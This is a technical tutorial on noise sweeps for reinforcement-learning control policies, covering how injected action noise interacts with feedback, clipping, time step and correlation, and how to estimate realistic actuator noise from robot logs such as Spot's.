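# Noise sweeps for learned continuous-control policies: how to measure robustness to exploration and actuator noise, and where the results mislead

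## What a noise sweep is and which questions it can answer

A noise sweep is a test of a trained control policy in which the tester adds random noise to every action, runs the task many times, records how well the policy performs, and then repeats this at higher noise levels. The results form a curve of performance against noise level. People who train robot controllers in simulation use such curves to judge how a controller will perform with imprecise motors and to compare training methods. The test takes little compute, but its results are easy to over-interpret because people can apply the same curve to several different questions, most of which require information the curve does not contain.

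A *policy* is the learned function that maps what the controller observes to an action. In continuous control, the action is a vector of real numbers, such as joint torques or target positions. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to obtain such a policy, adjusts the function by trial and error to collect more reward, a number the task assigns at every control step. An *episode* is one run of the task, the *horizon* is the number of control steps after which the tester scores it, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode. The policy and the controlled system form a *closed loop* in which each action changes the state and the policy computes its next action from that changed state, so a disturbance to one action affects all the later ones.

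### The definition

Write μ(s) for the action that the policy chooses in state s. During a sweep the system executes, in place of μ(s),

a = clip(μ(s) + σε)

where ε is a fresh vector of standard normal numbers at every step, σ is the noise level, and clip cuts each component back to its permitted range. The tester runs a batch of episodes at σ = 0, another at the next level, and so on, and never changes the policy. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MSK-Bench*, a benchmark of simulated human bodies driven by 416 muscles, use exactly this rule. Their actions lie between −1 and 1, their noise levels run from 0 to 0.20 in steps of 0.05, and the vertical axis is the success rate.

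Many learned policies output a probability distribution and sample an action from it. For these policies, μ(s) has to stand for either the mean or the most likely action. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses the most likely action. It trains policies with no external noise, then tests them with uniform noise added to that action and counts how often the policy avoids violating its constraints in 100 episodes. If a tester leaves sampling on, the injected noise is added to the policy's own, and σ = 0 no longer means zero noise.

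Keeping the policy fixed is just as important. The table titled "action-noise robustness" in *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports a legitimate experiment, but it isn't a noise sweep because the policies were trained separately at each noise level. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, mean return over ten training seeds falls from 4609 without noise to 4212 at σ = 0.05 and 2813 at σ = 0.10. The drop combines two effects, since noise made the task both harder to learn and harder to perform.

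### Exploration noise, actuator error and sensor noise

*Exploration noise* is randomness that the learning algorithm adds to actions so that the policy tries alternatives. The designer picks its size and can switch it off. For example, *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) perturbs the control signal with Gaussian noise while gathering training episodes, but not during testing. *Actuator error* is the difference between the commanded action and what the motors carry out. It comes from the hardware and can't be switched off, and only part of it is random.

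Exploration noise and actuator noise both enter between the policy and the system, and the same line of simulator code can represent either, so a curve measured for one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. To the policy, a noisy motor is part of the environment, and *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies noise added after the policy's output as a change in the transition dynamics, the rule by which actions move the state.

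Sensor noise enters earlier than action noise. It corrupts the observation, so the policy computes a precise response to the wrong state. Robustness to one doesn't necessarily carry over to the other, as a very small example shows.

### A loop small enough to work by hand

Let x be the position error of some device, a single number that should be zero. At each step the policy observes x and commands a correction u, and the actuator adds noise:

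x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + σε(t), with u(t) = −kx(t)

The number k is the policy's gain. Substituting gives x(t+1) = αx(t) + σε(t) with α = 1 − k, so α is the fraction of the error that remains after one step. A policy with k = 0.5 removes half the error at each step.

Set σ = 0.1 and follow one disturbance. The device sits at zero, the draw is ε = 1, and x jumps to 0.1. The policy observes 0.1 and commands −0.05, which leaves 0.05, then 0.025; after five corrections about 0.003 remains. The noise contribution to x at any moment is a sum of such fading pushes, with the latest at full size. The draws are independent, so their variances add:

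Var x(t) = σ²(1 + α² + α⁴ + … + α²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) = σ²(1 − α²ᵗ)/(1 − α²)

For α between −1 and 1, the standard deviation settles at σ/√(1 − α²), which is 1.15σ for k = 0.5 and 2.29σ for a gentler policy with k = 0.1.

If the commands from a noise-free run with k = 0.5 are replayed without feedback and with the same noise added, nothing corrects the pushes. After 50 steps the standard deviation is √50 σ, or 7.07σ, about six times as large as with feedback. σ alone therefore does not predict the effect of noise, because the feedback loop determines how long each push persists. Feedback can also amplify the noise. A gain above 2 overcorrects so strongly that α falls below −1, and every push grows.

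In the same loop, the gain multiplies sensor noise but not actuator noise. If the policy observes x + σε and the actuator is perfect, the update becomes x(t+1) = αx(t) − kσε(t), and the standard deviation of the true position settles at kσ/√(1 − α²).

| Policy | Error from actuator noise | Error from sensor noise |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1.15σ | 0.58σ |
| k = 0.1 | 2.29σ | 0.23σ |

The strong policy is more robust to motor noise and the gentle one is more robust to sensor noise, so we can't say which is more robust to noise without specifying where the noise enters.

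Much larger systems show the same kind of reversal. Ou and colleagues score robustness from 0 to 100 by the area under the success curve. Under action noise, DepRL, a learning method with enhanced exploration, scores 53.1, and DynSyn-SAC, a method that builds structure into the muscle commands, scores 46.7. Under observation noise, DynSyn-SAC scores higher, at 43.4 against 38.1 for DepRL. These are point estimates from policies trained separately for each task, and Ou and colleagues do not claim statistical dominance for any method. The linear loop does not explain their result, but it does show that this kind of reversal can have an ordinary cause.

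### Four questions put to one curve

Suppose the standard deviation of the device's position must be at most 0.3 after 50 steps, and the random part of the measured actuator error has σ = 0.1.

Only the point on the curve at the realistic noise level helps answer whether the policy will work on this hardware. If that level is σ = 0.1, the policy with k = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.115 and the one with k = 0.1 has 0.229, so both pass. Even a dramatic collapse at σ = 1 is then irrelevant. Without a measurement of the actuator, the question can't be answered because nobody knows which point to read.

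To find out how much margin a policy has, the tester needs the noise level at which its performance stops meeting the requirement. The two policies reach the error limit of 0.3 at σ = 0.26 and σ = 0.13, which are 2.6 and 1.3 times the realistic level. Margin depends on the requirement as much as on the policy. If the permitted error were halved, the gentle policy would fail on the actual hardware.

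A sweep can show which of two policies is more robust without the hardware measurement if one curve stays above the other throughout. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on σ and the tester needs the measurement. The tester also has to decide whether to compare raw scores or percentage losses. Wibowo and colleagues report both, because a smaller relative loss does not necessarily mean a higher score. A policy that falls from 1000 to 700 has lost 30 per cent but still scores higher than one that falls from 500 to 450, a loss of 10 per cent.

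Comparing a policy's performance at σ = 0 with its performance at the training noise level shows the effect of switching exploration off. This comparison doesn't involve actuator noise. For the other questions, σ = 0 represents perfect hardware, but here it is a departure from the training conditions. If a policy does better at σ = 0 than at its training level, exploration noise was reducing its performance, but we can't infer from that alone how it would perform with a worn gearbox.

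### A model case from 2022

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) has a design that many later tests resemble. The study is now useful mainly for that design. It compared algorithms that were standard or state of the art at the time, so their ranking is weak evidence about current methods.

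The task was cart-pole, in which a cart slides along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The policy observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and its action is one horizontal force in newtons. The simulator came from *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a suite built to let researchers inject repeatable disturbances into control inputs, measurements and physics.

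Glossop and colleagues compared four algorithms in their main experiments. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) rewards the policy for randomness as well as success, which keeps it exploring. The other two are designed for robustness. Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) trains the policy against a learned adversary that tries to destabilise it, and RAP uses a population of adversaries instead of one.

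Glossop and colleagues trained the policies from random initial states without injected disturbances, except for the adversaries in RARL and RAP. For the tests, they fixed one initial state and ran 25 episodes of at most 250 steps. They injected each disturbance at one of three sites: a force added to the action, an error added to the four observed numbers, or a tapping force on the pole, which they count as a disturbance of the dynamics. They raised each disturbance from levels that most policies withstood to levels at which all failed. The reward at each step was exp(−cost), where the cost grows with the squared distance from the goal and with control effort, so the maximum is 1. The score was the average reward per step, averaged over the 25 episodes.

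Every episode starts from the same state, so a deterministic policy at σ = 0 would produce the same episode 25 times. All the spread at higher levels therefore comes from the noise, which makes the comparison clean but leaves other starting states untested. Dividing by episode length is a bigger problem, because the score leaves out the reward a policy misses when it fails early. A policy that earns 40 points in 50 steps and then drops the pole scores 0.8, whereas dividing by the full 250 steps would give 0.16.

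With white noise on the actions, all four algorithms held up well, and RAP scored slightly higher than the others. With white noise on the dynamics, all four declined roughly linearly, and RARL and RAP showed no significant advantage over PPO. A supplementary table gives PPO's root-mean-squared error as 0.215 without noise, 0.197 under action noise of scale 1 and 0.264 at scale 3. The drop at scale 1 is too small to show that a little noise helps, because three tables in the same supplement list undisturbed PPO at 0.179, 0.202 and 0.215, a range wider than the drop.

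The study's main conclusion is that policies tolerate disturbances to actions better than disturbances to observations or dynamics. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) appears to describe this study, and presents the conclusion as a finding about types of noise. For white noise, however, the main experiments support only the comparison with dynamics. Glossop and colleagues report that policies handle white noise on observations and actions similarly well, and the contrast with observations comes largely from sustained and periodic disturbances. The action and observation curves also can't be compared on a common scale, because one horizontal axis is in newtons and another mixes metres, radians and their rates.

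### How benchmarks now package the test

In 2022, researchers running such a study had to choose the injection sites, the levels and the score by hand. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turned most of these choices into settings. The benchmark covers more than sixty tasks, from simple two-dimensional walkers to humanoids and groups of cooperating agents. Modules called disruptors alter the observed state or reward, the action, or the environment itself. The user chooses random or adversarial disturbances, or a shift in the physics, and sets how often they occur.

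Their separation of two evaluation settings is the most useful part for reading a sweep. In the "in-training" setting, the disruptor acts during both training and testing, while in the "post-training" setting it acts only during testing. Only the post-training setting is a noise sweep as defined above. The in-training setting tests whether an algorithm can learn a good policy in a noisy world, as the *SafeExplorer* experiment does. Plots from the two settings can have identical axis labels, so a reader has to check which setting each plot uses before comparing them.

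For PPO on HalfCheetah in the post-training setting, Wibowo and colleagues list benchmark returns of 5751 without noise, 3790 with action noise of σ = 0.10 and 3072 at σ = 0.15, losses of 34 and 47 per cent. Observation noise at the same two levels reduces the return to 901 and 616. They warn that equal standard deviations need not be equally strong disturbances at different sites, so these figures don't establish that sensors matter more than motors. With action noise, a third of the return is lost by the first nonzero level, and without measurements between 0 and 0.10 we can't tell whether the decline was gradual or sudden. Two such levels can support a rough comparison between algorithms tested in the same way, but they are too few to estimate a margin.

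A packaged test includes decisions that its user did not make. Robust-Gymnasium's *Disruptor Modules*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, shows the code for Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motors. The Gaussian option adds the same random number to all eight components of the action, whereas the definition above uses eight independent draws, and the code shown has no clipping step. It also computes the penalty for control effort after adding the noise to the action. The penalty is half the sum of the squared components, so for the same commanded actions, noise of size σ increases it by an average of 4σ² per step, even if the robot's motion does not change. At σ = 0.5 the increase is 1 point per step, which equals the reward for staying upright.

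## Injecting the noise: units, clipping, time step and correlation

Two tests of the same policy on the same simulated robot can both use σ = 0.1 and still differ several-fold in how much the noise disturbs the robot. The noise level σ sets only the spread of a single random draw. The effect on the robot also depends on the action's units and limits, how often the code draws new noise, and whether successive draws are correlated.

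### Units and the kind of command

Many simulated tasks scale every action component to the range −1 to 1 and convert it to physical units afterwards. If the physical limits are a_min and a_max, the conversion is

σ_physical = σ (a_max − a_min)/2

If σ is a fraction of each motor's torque limit, σ = 0.05 means noise of 4 N·m at an 80 N·m hip motor and 1 N·m at a 20 N·m ankle motor. This scaling suits motors whose error grows in proportion to their rating, but it is wrong for motors whose errors are the same size in N·m.

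The same noise level can be a different fraction of the action range in different tasks. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, added Gaussian noise to the actions of nine policies, trained with three algorithms on each of three tasks. They used the same ten levels, from 0 to 0.3, in every task. Actions range from −2 to 2 in the pendulum task and from −1 to 1 in the lunar lander and two-legged walker tasks, so the highest level is 15 per cent of the half-range in the first and 30 per cent in the other two. At least seven of the nine policies showed no significant drop in performance. Maran and colleagues describe the noise as growing until it is "close to the radius of the action space", but the levels in their appendix show tolerance only up to 15 or 30 per cent of that radius.

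The meaning of σ is ambiguous. Maran and colleagues call it the standard deviation in the caption to their plot, but in the appendix they write the noise as N(0, σI), which by the usual convention makes σ the variance. The highest noise level, σ = 0.3, would then have a standard deviation of √0.3, or about 0.55. The code probably uses 0.3 as the standard deviation, but anyone repeating the test has to guess.

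The effect of noise also depends on the kind of command the policy outputs. Some policies output a torque, while others output a target joint angle that a faster inner controller turns into torque, typically by multiplying the gap between target and actual angle by a stiffness and subtracting a damping term. With a stiffness of 50 N·m per radian, noise of 0.02 rad on the target produces torque noise of 1 N·m. This is not equivalent to adding 1 N·m of noise to a direct torque command, because the inner controller keeps pulling the joint towards the target, whereas nothing opposes noise on a direct torque command until the policy reacts.

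A simple model shows how much the inner controller can filter out. Suppose it closes a fraction c of the gap during each policy step, so that the joint angle q follows

q(t+1) = q(t) + c(target + σε(t) − q(t))

This is the linear loop again with α = 1 − c and noise of size cσ, so for a constant target the joint angle has a standard deviation of σ√(c/(2 − c)). With c = 0.2 that is 0.33σ, so the joint moves a third as much as the noisy target. A policy that commands positions can therefore look more robust than one that commands torques because of the inner controller, which isn't part of either policy. To compare them, the tester should inject the same torque noise at the motor, after any inner controller.

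### Clipping

Take one action component with limits −1 and 1, and a policy that commands the upper limit, μ = 1. Half of the noise draws are positive, and the clip cancels all of them. As long as σ is small enough that the lower limit plays no part, the executed action is

a = 1 + σ min(ε, 0)

For a standard normal ε, the mean of min(ε, 0) is −1/√(2π), or −0.40. Its mean square is ½, so its variance is ½ − 1/(2π) = 0.34 and its standard deviation is 0.58. When the policy's action is at the upper limit of 1, clipping therefore shifts the mean executed action by −0.40σ and reduces its standard deviation from σ to 0.58σ. At σ = 0.3, the mean is 0.88 and the standard deviation is 0.18, while a reader would expect 1.00 and 0.30 from the σ axis.

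At higher noise levels, the opposite limit also matters. The table compares a policy that commands the centre of the range with one that commands the upper limit.

| Nominal σ | Spread, command at 0 | Mean, command at 1 | Spread, command at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.93 |

Actions confined to this range can have a standard deviation of at most 1, which they reach only when they are split equally between the two limits. When σ rises from 2 to 5, the nominal noise grows by 150 per cent, but the spread of the executed actions around a central command grows by only about 10 per cent. If a performance curve levels off in that region, the most likely reason is that the executed noise has almost stopped growing.

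Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) took this into account when they chose noise scales between 0.1 and 1.7 for their large study of exploration, *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They note that much larger scales amount to random choices between the smallest and largest action and differ little from one another. Their procedure clips the noise to [−1, 1], rescales it to the physical range, adds it to the action and clips the sum. At a scale of 1.7, the first clip alone puts 56 per cent of the draws at a limit and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.84.

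The paper's printed formula adds the midpoint of the action range to the noise. This has no effect when the range is symmetric about zero, because the midpoint is zero. For actions between 0 and 1, however, the formula would add a constant 0.5 to every action.

This matters because many trained policies constantly use their action limits. Control engineers call a controller that switches between extremes *bang-bang*. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains why learning can produce one. If the reward depends only on the state, and the action enters the dynamics linearly, then the quantity to maximise at each instant is linear in the action, so it is greatest at one end of the action's range. With a quadratic penalty on effort, this generally no longer holds, and intermediate actions can be best.

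Seyde and colleagues sorted the actions of trained Gaussian policies into eleven bins over 1000 steps. On simulated finger, walker and quadruped tasks, the policies consistently chose extreme actions. On cart-pole swing-up, they used the extremes to swing the pole up and near-zero forces to balance it. Seyde and colleagues also trained policies that could choose only the extremes, and these generally matched the Gaussian ones but scored lower where the task penalised effort. In a noise sweep on the cart-pole task, clipping would therefore weaken the noise during the swing-up and leave it at nearly full strength during balancing, even though the nominal σ is the same in both phases.

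Clipping can mislead in either direction. A policy that commands actions near the limits receives less random disturbance than one that commands moderate actions, so it can look more robust at the same σ. But clipping also moves its average action towards the centre, which reduces its control authority. Suppose a robot arm needs 95 per cent of its maximum torque to hold a load. Under clipped Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 of maximum torque, the average torque is about 85 per cent and the arm sinks. A real motor whose error stayed symmetric near full torque would, on average, hold the load.

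The robustness tests by Seyde and colleagues don't show which effect is larger, because they didn't include action noise. Bang-bang and Gaussian policies were about equally robust when the tests degraded the sensors and reduced the control frequency. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the robot's dynamics smooth out abrupt commands. The same smoothing should weaken independent action noise, though it can't undo a shift in the average.

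*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that rewards a policy for predictable trajectories. Across eight simulated tasks, with 20 training runs and 30 test episodes per run, the method kept a higher average return under action noise than the methods it was compared with. The noisy actions were clipped to [−1, 1] because the simulator required it. Five of the eight tasks use the finger, walker or quadruped, where Seyde and colleagues found actions at the extremes, so clipping probably removed a good part of the noise. The method may well be more robust, but if its policies choose actions at the limits more often than the others do, clipping also removed more of their noise and made their test easier.

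Clipping can change the mean and spread of the injected noise, so the test code logs the noise actually executed. At every step it records the difference between the executed action and the policy's noiseless action, clipped to the permitted range. From this log the tester computes the mean and standard deviation for each action component, and the share of steps in which clipping changed the action. If two policies received different amounts of noise at the same σ, the tester can compare them at equal executed standard deviation, while also checking the shift in the mean.

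The order in which the code clips the action and adds the noise also needs care. Some policy networks have unbounded outputs and can command 1.5 where the limit is 1. If the code adds noise of σ = 0.3 to the 1.5 and then clips, the noise changes the executed action only when it falls below −0.5, which happens in fewer than 5 per cent of steps. If the code clips the command to 1, adds the noise and clips again, the noise changes the action in half of the steps. Where the simulator accepts actions slightly beyond the limit, the code can omit the second clip, which represents a motor whose output varies around its rated maximum.

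### Time step

Suppose a random force of standard deviation σ acts on a mass m, and the code draws a new force at every control step of length dt. Each draw changes the velocity by σε dt/m. The variance of that change is σ²dt²/m², and there are 1/dt draws per second, so the velocity variance accumulated per second is

σ²dt/m²

Halving the step halves this. For a mass of 1 kg and σ = 1 N, the velocity has a standard deviation of 0.14 m/s after one second at 50 steps per second, and 0.10 m/s at 100 steps per second. The individual pushes are as strong as before, but each lasts half as long and more of them cancel. To keep the accumulated variance the same, σ²dt has to stay constant, which gives the correction

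σ(dt) = σ₀ √(dt₀/dt)

where σ₀ is the noise level at the reference step dt₀. Moving from 50 to 100 steps per second requires 1.41 N in place of 1 N.

The correction also works approximately under feedback. If the command in the linear loop is a velocity, halving the time step means that each noise draw moves the device by 0.5σ. For the gentle policy with k = 0.1, keeping the same rate of decay in real time means that a fraction √0.9 of the error remains after each new step. The settled spread then falls from 2.29σ to 1.58σ, and multiplying the noise by √2 raises it to 2.24σ.

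The formula applies to forces and velocities, whose effect grows with the time they act. If each draw instead moves the device by a distance that doesn't depend on the step length, halving the step doubles the accumulated variance, because there are twice as many draws per second. The tester then has to divide σ by √2. Applying the force correction here would make the mismatch worse.

Simulators often compute the physics in several small steps within each control step, so the description "Gaussian force noise with σ = 1 N" is ambiguous. The code could redraw the force at every physics step or hold it for the whole control step. With ten physics steps per control step, redrawing the force makes the velocity spread √10 (about 3.2) times smaller than holding it.

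Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, consider a policy that explores by taking a random action with a fixed probability at every step. They prove that as the time step shrinks to zero, the randomness averages out and the system follows a deterministic path governed by the average effect of the actions.

When a policy commands the upper action limit and the noise has σ = 0.3, clipping reduces the average executed action to 0.88 at any control rate. As the rate rises, the effect of the random spread disappears, but the shift of −0.12 stays. For a policy that often commands actions at the limits, a sweep at a very high control rate therefore mostly measures how well the policy performs with weaker motors.

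Running one policy at several rates usually doesn't remove the issue, because a policy trained at 50 steps per second forms a different closed loop at 100. The correction is mainly useful for comparing sweeps from different simulators, or from a simulator and a robot. It also requires larger noise at higher rates. The 1 N in the example becomes 3.2 N at 500 steps per second, and at some rate the required noise exceeds what the action range permits. Noise that persists over a fixed time avoids this limit.

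### Correlation

White noise has no memory. A simple kind of noise with memory carries a fraction ρ of its current value into the next step:

n(t+1) = ρn(t) + √(1 − ρ²) σε(t)

The square root keeps the standard deviation at σ for every ρ, so a histogram of the noise looks the same whether ρ is 0 or 0.9, and only the order of the values differs.

Put this noise into the linear loop, x(t+1) = αx(t) + n(t), and let V be the settled variance of x and C the covariance between x and the current noise. Squaring the update and averaging gives

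V = α²V + 2αC + σ²

To find C, multiply the updates for x and n and average. The new random draw is independent of everything before it, so C = ρ(αC + σ²), and therefore C = ρσ²/(1 − αρ). Substituting gives

V = σ²(1 + αρ)/((1 − αρ)(1 − α²))

With ρ = 0, this reduces to the earlier white-noise result. The table shows the settled standard deviation for three gains. Its last column gives the limit as ρ approaches 1, where each episode has one constant random offset and the standard deviation is σ/k.

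| Policy | White noise | ρ = 0.9 | Constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 2.29σ | 7.08σ | 10σ |
| k = 0.5 | 1.15σ | 1.87σ | 2σ |
| k = 1.5 | 1.15σ | 0.71σ | 0.67σ |

Correlating the noise over time triples the gentle policy's error. At σ = 0.1, the error was within the earlier limit of 0.3 under white noise, but with ρ = 0.9 it reaches 0.71, more than twice the limit.

The policies with k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 have identical errors under white noise at every σ, so no white-noise sweep can distinguish them. With ρ = 0.9, the policy with k = 0.5 has 2.6 times the error of the other. The policy with k = 1.5 overshoots zero after each push, and the next push, probably in the same direction as the last, brings it back, so correlated noise is not always a harder test than white noise.

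Independence alone does not stop the effect of zero-mean noise from accumulating over the horizon, as the earlier replay without feedback showed. How far the error grows depends on both the policy and the correlation of the noise. This qualifies Maran and colleagues' explanation for the small losses in their sweep, which is that the effect of independent, zero-mean noise does not accumulate.

Reinforcement learning libraries commonly offer correlated noise as an *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, a random walk with a pull back towards zero. In continuous time it obeys dz = −κz dt + σ dB, where B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and κ sets the strength of the pull. Sampled every dt seconds, it is the noise above with ρ = e^(−κdt). It stays correlated for about 1/κ seconds, its correlation time, whatever the step. Tallec and colleagues recommend it for exploration because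 its effect does not vanish as the step shrinks. For a noise sweep, the tester can fix the standard deviation and the correlation time in seconds, then compute ρ for each control rate. For example, ρ = 0.9 at 50 steps per second gives a correlation time of 0.19 seconds, and keeping that time at 500 steps per second requires ρ = 0.99.

The σ of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is not the standard deviation of the noise. Hollenstein and colleagues list the defaults of a widely used library as a mean-reversion rate of 0.15, a time step of 0.01 and σ = 0.1. With these settings, the noise starts at zero, and its standard deviation is 0.01 after one step, 0.09 after 100 steps and 0.18 in the long run. Its correlation time is about 670 steps. Setting σ to 0.1 for both white noise and this process therefore produces disturbances that differ in size as well as persistence, and a short episode ends before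 the process reaches its long-run standard deviation.

Hollenstein and colleagues ran policies with exploration noise switched on at various stages of training and compared returns at equal nominal scales. White noise gave higher returns than Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise in five of six tasks. They note that many environments add up the actions over time, so persistent noise carries the system further. The linear loop supports this explanation, but with these defaults the long-run standard deviation of the correlated noise is also 1.8 times its nominal scale before clipping, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation. It also wasn't a noise sweep, because the policies had trained with the noise in question.

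Another family, *coloured noise*, has a power spectrum proportional to f^(−β), where f is frequency. White noise has β = 0, pink noise β = 1 and red noise β = 2. A higher β puts more of the power in slow variations. The usual way to generate coloured noise, described in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026), is to draw a long block of white noise for each action component, Fourier transform it, rescale the amplitude at each frequency to match the desired spectrum, and transform back. Pink noise has no single correlation time. Its slowest variations are as long as the block, so changing the block length changes the test.

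Most recommendations about noise colour come from work on which noise helps a policy learn. Eberhard and colleagues recommended pink noise as the default in 2023. *Fade to... Red?* (2026) compares noise colours and schedules on four tasks with a robot arm and a robot hand, and suggests red noise instead of white for off-policy algorithms. A sweep meant to represent a motor needs noise with the same correlation over time as that motor's error.

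Noise can also be correlated across motors. If eight motors push a body in the same direction, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the total force has a standard deviation of √8 σ, or about 2.8σ. If all eight receive the same draw, as in the Ant code of Robust-Gymnasium, the standard deviation is 8σ. Where the motors push in opposite directions, the shared draw cancels, so the effect depends on the robot's geometry and posture.

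### What a report must state

To repeat a noise sweep, another tester needs the policy, the task and the following details:

1. The command (torque, velocity or position target), its physical limits for each component, and the gains and rate of any inner controller.
2. Every noise level tested, as a standard deviation in physical units.
3. The order in which the code clips the command, adds the noise and clips again.
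4. The control step, the physics step, how long the code holds each draw, and the horizon in seconds.
5. The distribution of the noise and its correlation time, its value at the start of an episode, and whether components share draws. Coloured noise also needs its exponent and block length.
6. The mean and standard deviation of the executed noise for each policy and level, with the share of steps in which the clip changed the action.

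A paper can report most of these settings in a few lines. For example, You et al. state that they add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each component of the chosen action, then clip the result to [−1, 1], and that episodes last 1000 steps. But readers can't calculate the executed noise from these settings without running the policy again, because it depends on which part of the action range the policy uses at each noise level.

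## Setting the noise range against measured actuator error

Listing every setting makes a noise sweep repeatable, but its noise levels can still be far from those of a real motor. To judge whether a policy will work on a particular robot, the tester needs the *realistic noise level*, the σ that matches the random part of that robot's actuator error. Ranges chosen without measuring this error support different conclusions.

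### How testers choose a range

Glossop and colleagues raised each disturbance until every policy failed. A range chosen this way shows which policy fails first and how suddenly, but not whether any of them fails early enough to matter. Under a constant push on the cart, for example, PPO kept an almost ideal score up to 5 N. Whether 5 N is a generous margin depends on the errors of a real motor, and the simulated cart has none. The upper end of the range also depends on which policies are tested, because a single stronger policy would extend the range for all the others.

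Other ranges are round numbers in normalised action units. In *Quantification before Selection*, Xu, Ma and Li (2022) tested policies at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.4 on Hopper and Walker, simulated robots with one and two legs, and averaged the score over 30 episodes. The policies were trained with Active Dynamics Preference, which varies the simulated robot's masses and friction and favours the variations the policy can learn most from. On Walker, these policies held up better than those from the competing methods.

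Xu and colleagues cite noise in real actuators as the reason for the test, but they give no measurement to support the range, and the simulated Hopper has no motors to measure. Their noise levels can be used to compare training methods under the same disturbance, but not to support claims about a robot. The range starts at 0.1, so it would exclude a motor with an error of 0.03.

A tester who has measured the actuator's error can express noise levels as multiples of it. Performance at a multiple of 1 is what to expect on the hardware, and performance at higher multiples shows the safety margin. In *Model-free reinforcement learning with noisy actions for automated experimental control in optics*, Richtmann, Schmiesing and colleagues (2024) used multiples from 0 to 3 of the error they had measured in motorised mirrors. This scale is the most informative for deployment, but an error in the measurement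 shifts every point on it.

### From a motor log to a noise level

The tester sends the device from the linear loop 2000 random commands u, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and logs the movement that follows each one. The raw actuator error is the movement minus the command. Suppose the motor delivers only 80 per cent of each command and adds random error with σ = 0.1, and the tester calculates each movement by subtracting two position readings, each with a random error of standard deviation 0.03. The raw error then has a standard deviation of 0.159, so using it as σ would overstate the motor's random error by more than half.

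Removing the mean doesn't help in this case, because positive and negative commands are equally common and the shortfalls cancel. The tester has to fit the error as a function of the command:

e = b₀ + b₁u + r

Here b₀ is a constant offset, b₁ is the error per unit of command, and r is the residual left by the fit. With b₁ = −0.2, the residual has a standard deviation of 0.109. Error in the position readings contributes 2 × 0.03² to the residual's variance. Subtracting this leaves a standard deviation of 0.100, which is the motor's own random error.

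On a real robot, the predictable part usually needs more terms, such as earlier commands, speed, load and direction of movement. Uncorrected delay can distort the error estimate the most. If the log pairs each movement with the wrong command, and successive commands are independent, even a perfect motor appears to have an error √2 times as large as the spread of the commands. For the device, that would be 0.82. The tester therefore aligns the commands and movements in time before fitting anything. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, measured how long the four-legged robot Spot took to confirm a motor command, and gave their simulated motors a 5-millisecond delay.

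Random commands also matter because a policy's own commands react to earlier errors. If those errors persist, the fit can include part of the noise in the predicted response to the command. But random commands may produce movements the policy never makes. A sensible compromise is to fit the predictable part on random commands, then check the spread of the residual while the policy is running.

If the sensor's error is unknown, the tester can estimate it from a log. Miller and colleagues recorded Spot's state estimates during a conservative walk, separated each signal into frequencies, and calculated the noise from the average power in the upper half of the frequency range (12.5 to 25 Hz at 50 readings per second), after rescaling by frequency. The estimate is accurate only if real motion contributes little in this band. Foot impacts also produce fast motion, so the estimate may include some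 real motion. They used the estimate to add noise to the policy's observations in training, but a tester could also subtract it from a measured actuator error.

The tester estimates ρ, the correlation over time in the noise described earlier, by multiplying each residual by the next one, averaging the products and dividing by the variance. Correlation makes the estimate of σ less precise. With n independent residuals, the relative standard error of σ is about 1/√(2n), or 1.6 per cent for 2000 samples. If ρ = 0.9, those 2000 samples give only as precise an estimate as 210 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 5 per cent. That error is still usually small compared with the differences between slow and fast movements, light and heavy loads, or one joint and another, so the tester measures these conditions separately.

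Dividing σ by half the action range converts it to normalised units. The converted σ still applies only to a particular time step, so the tester also records how long each error lasted and applies the earlier correction if the simulator uses a different time step.

### Walking commands on Boston Dynamics Spot

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) made this kind of measurement on Spot in *Rethinking Sim2Real*. Their policies guide the robot through buildings by outputting a forward, a sideways and a turning velocity once a second. The manufacturer's controller turns these velocities into leg movements, so the actuator here is the whole walking robot, including that controller.

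In an empty room, Truong and colleagues commanded random velocities for about a second each and compared each command with the final velocity. They collected 6000 samples while commanding all three velocities at once, and another 6000 while commanding one at a time, 2000 for each. The table gives the standard deviations, with each as a fraction of the policy's velocity limit in brackets.

| Direction | One velocity at a time | All three at once |
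|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.036 m/s (0.07) | 0.054 m/s (0.11) |
| Sideways | 0.044 m/s (0.09) | 0.065 m/s (0.13) |
| Turning | 1.47°/s (0.09) | 2.60°/s (0.15) |

The errors are about 50 to 80 per cent larger when the robot moves in several directions at once. With thousands of samples, that difference is far too large to be chance. The navigation policy commands all three velocities together, so the right-hand column applies. Measuring one direction at a time would have set the realistic noise level about a third too low.

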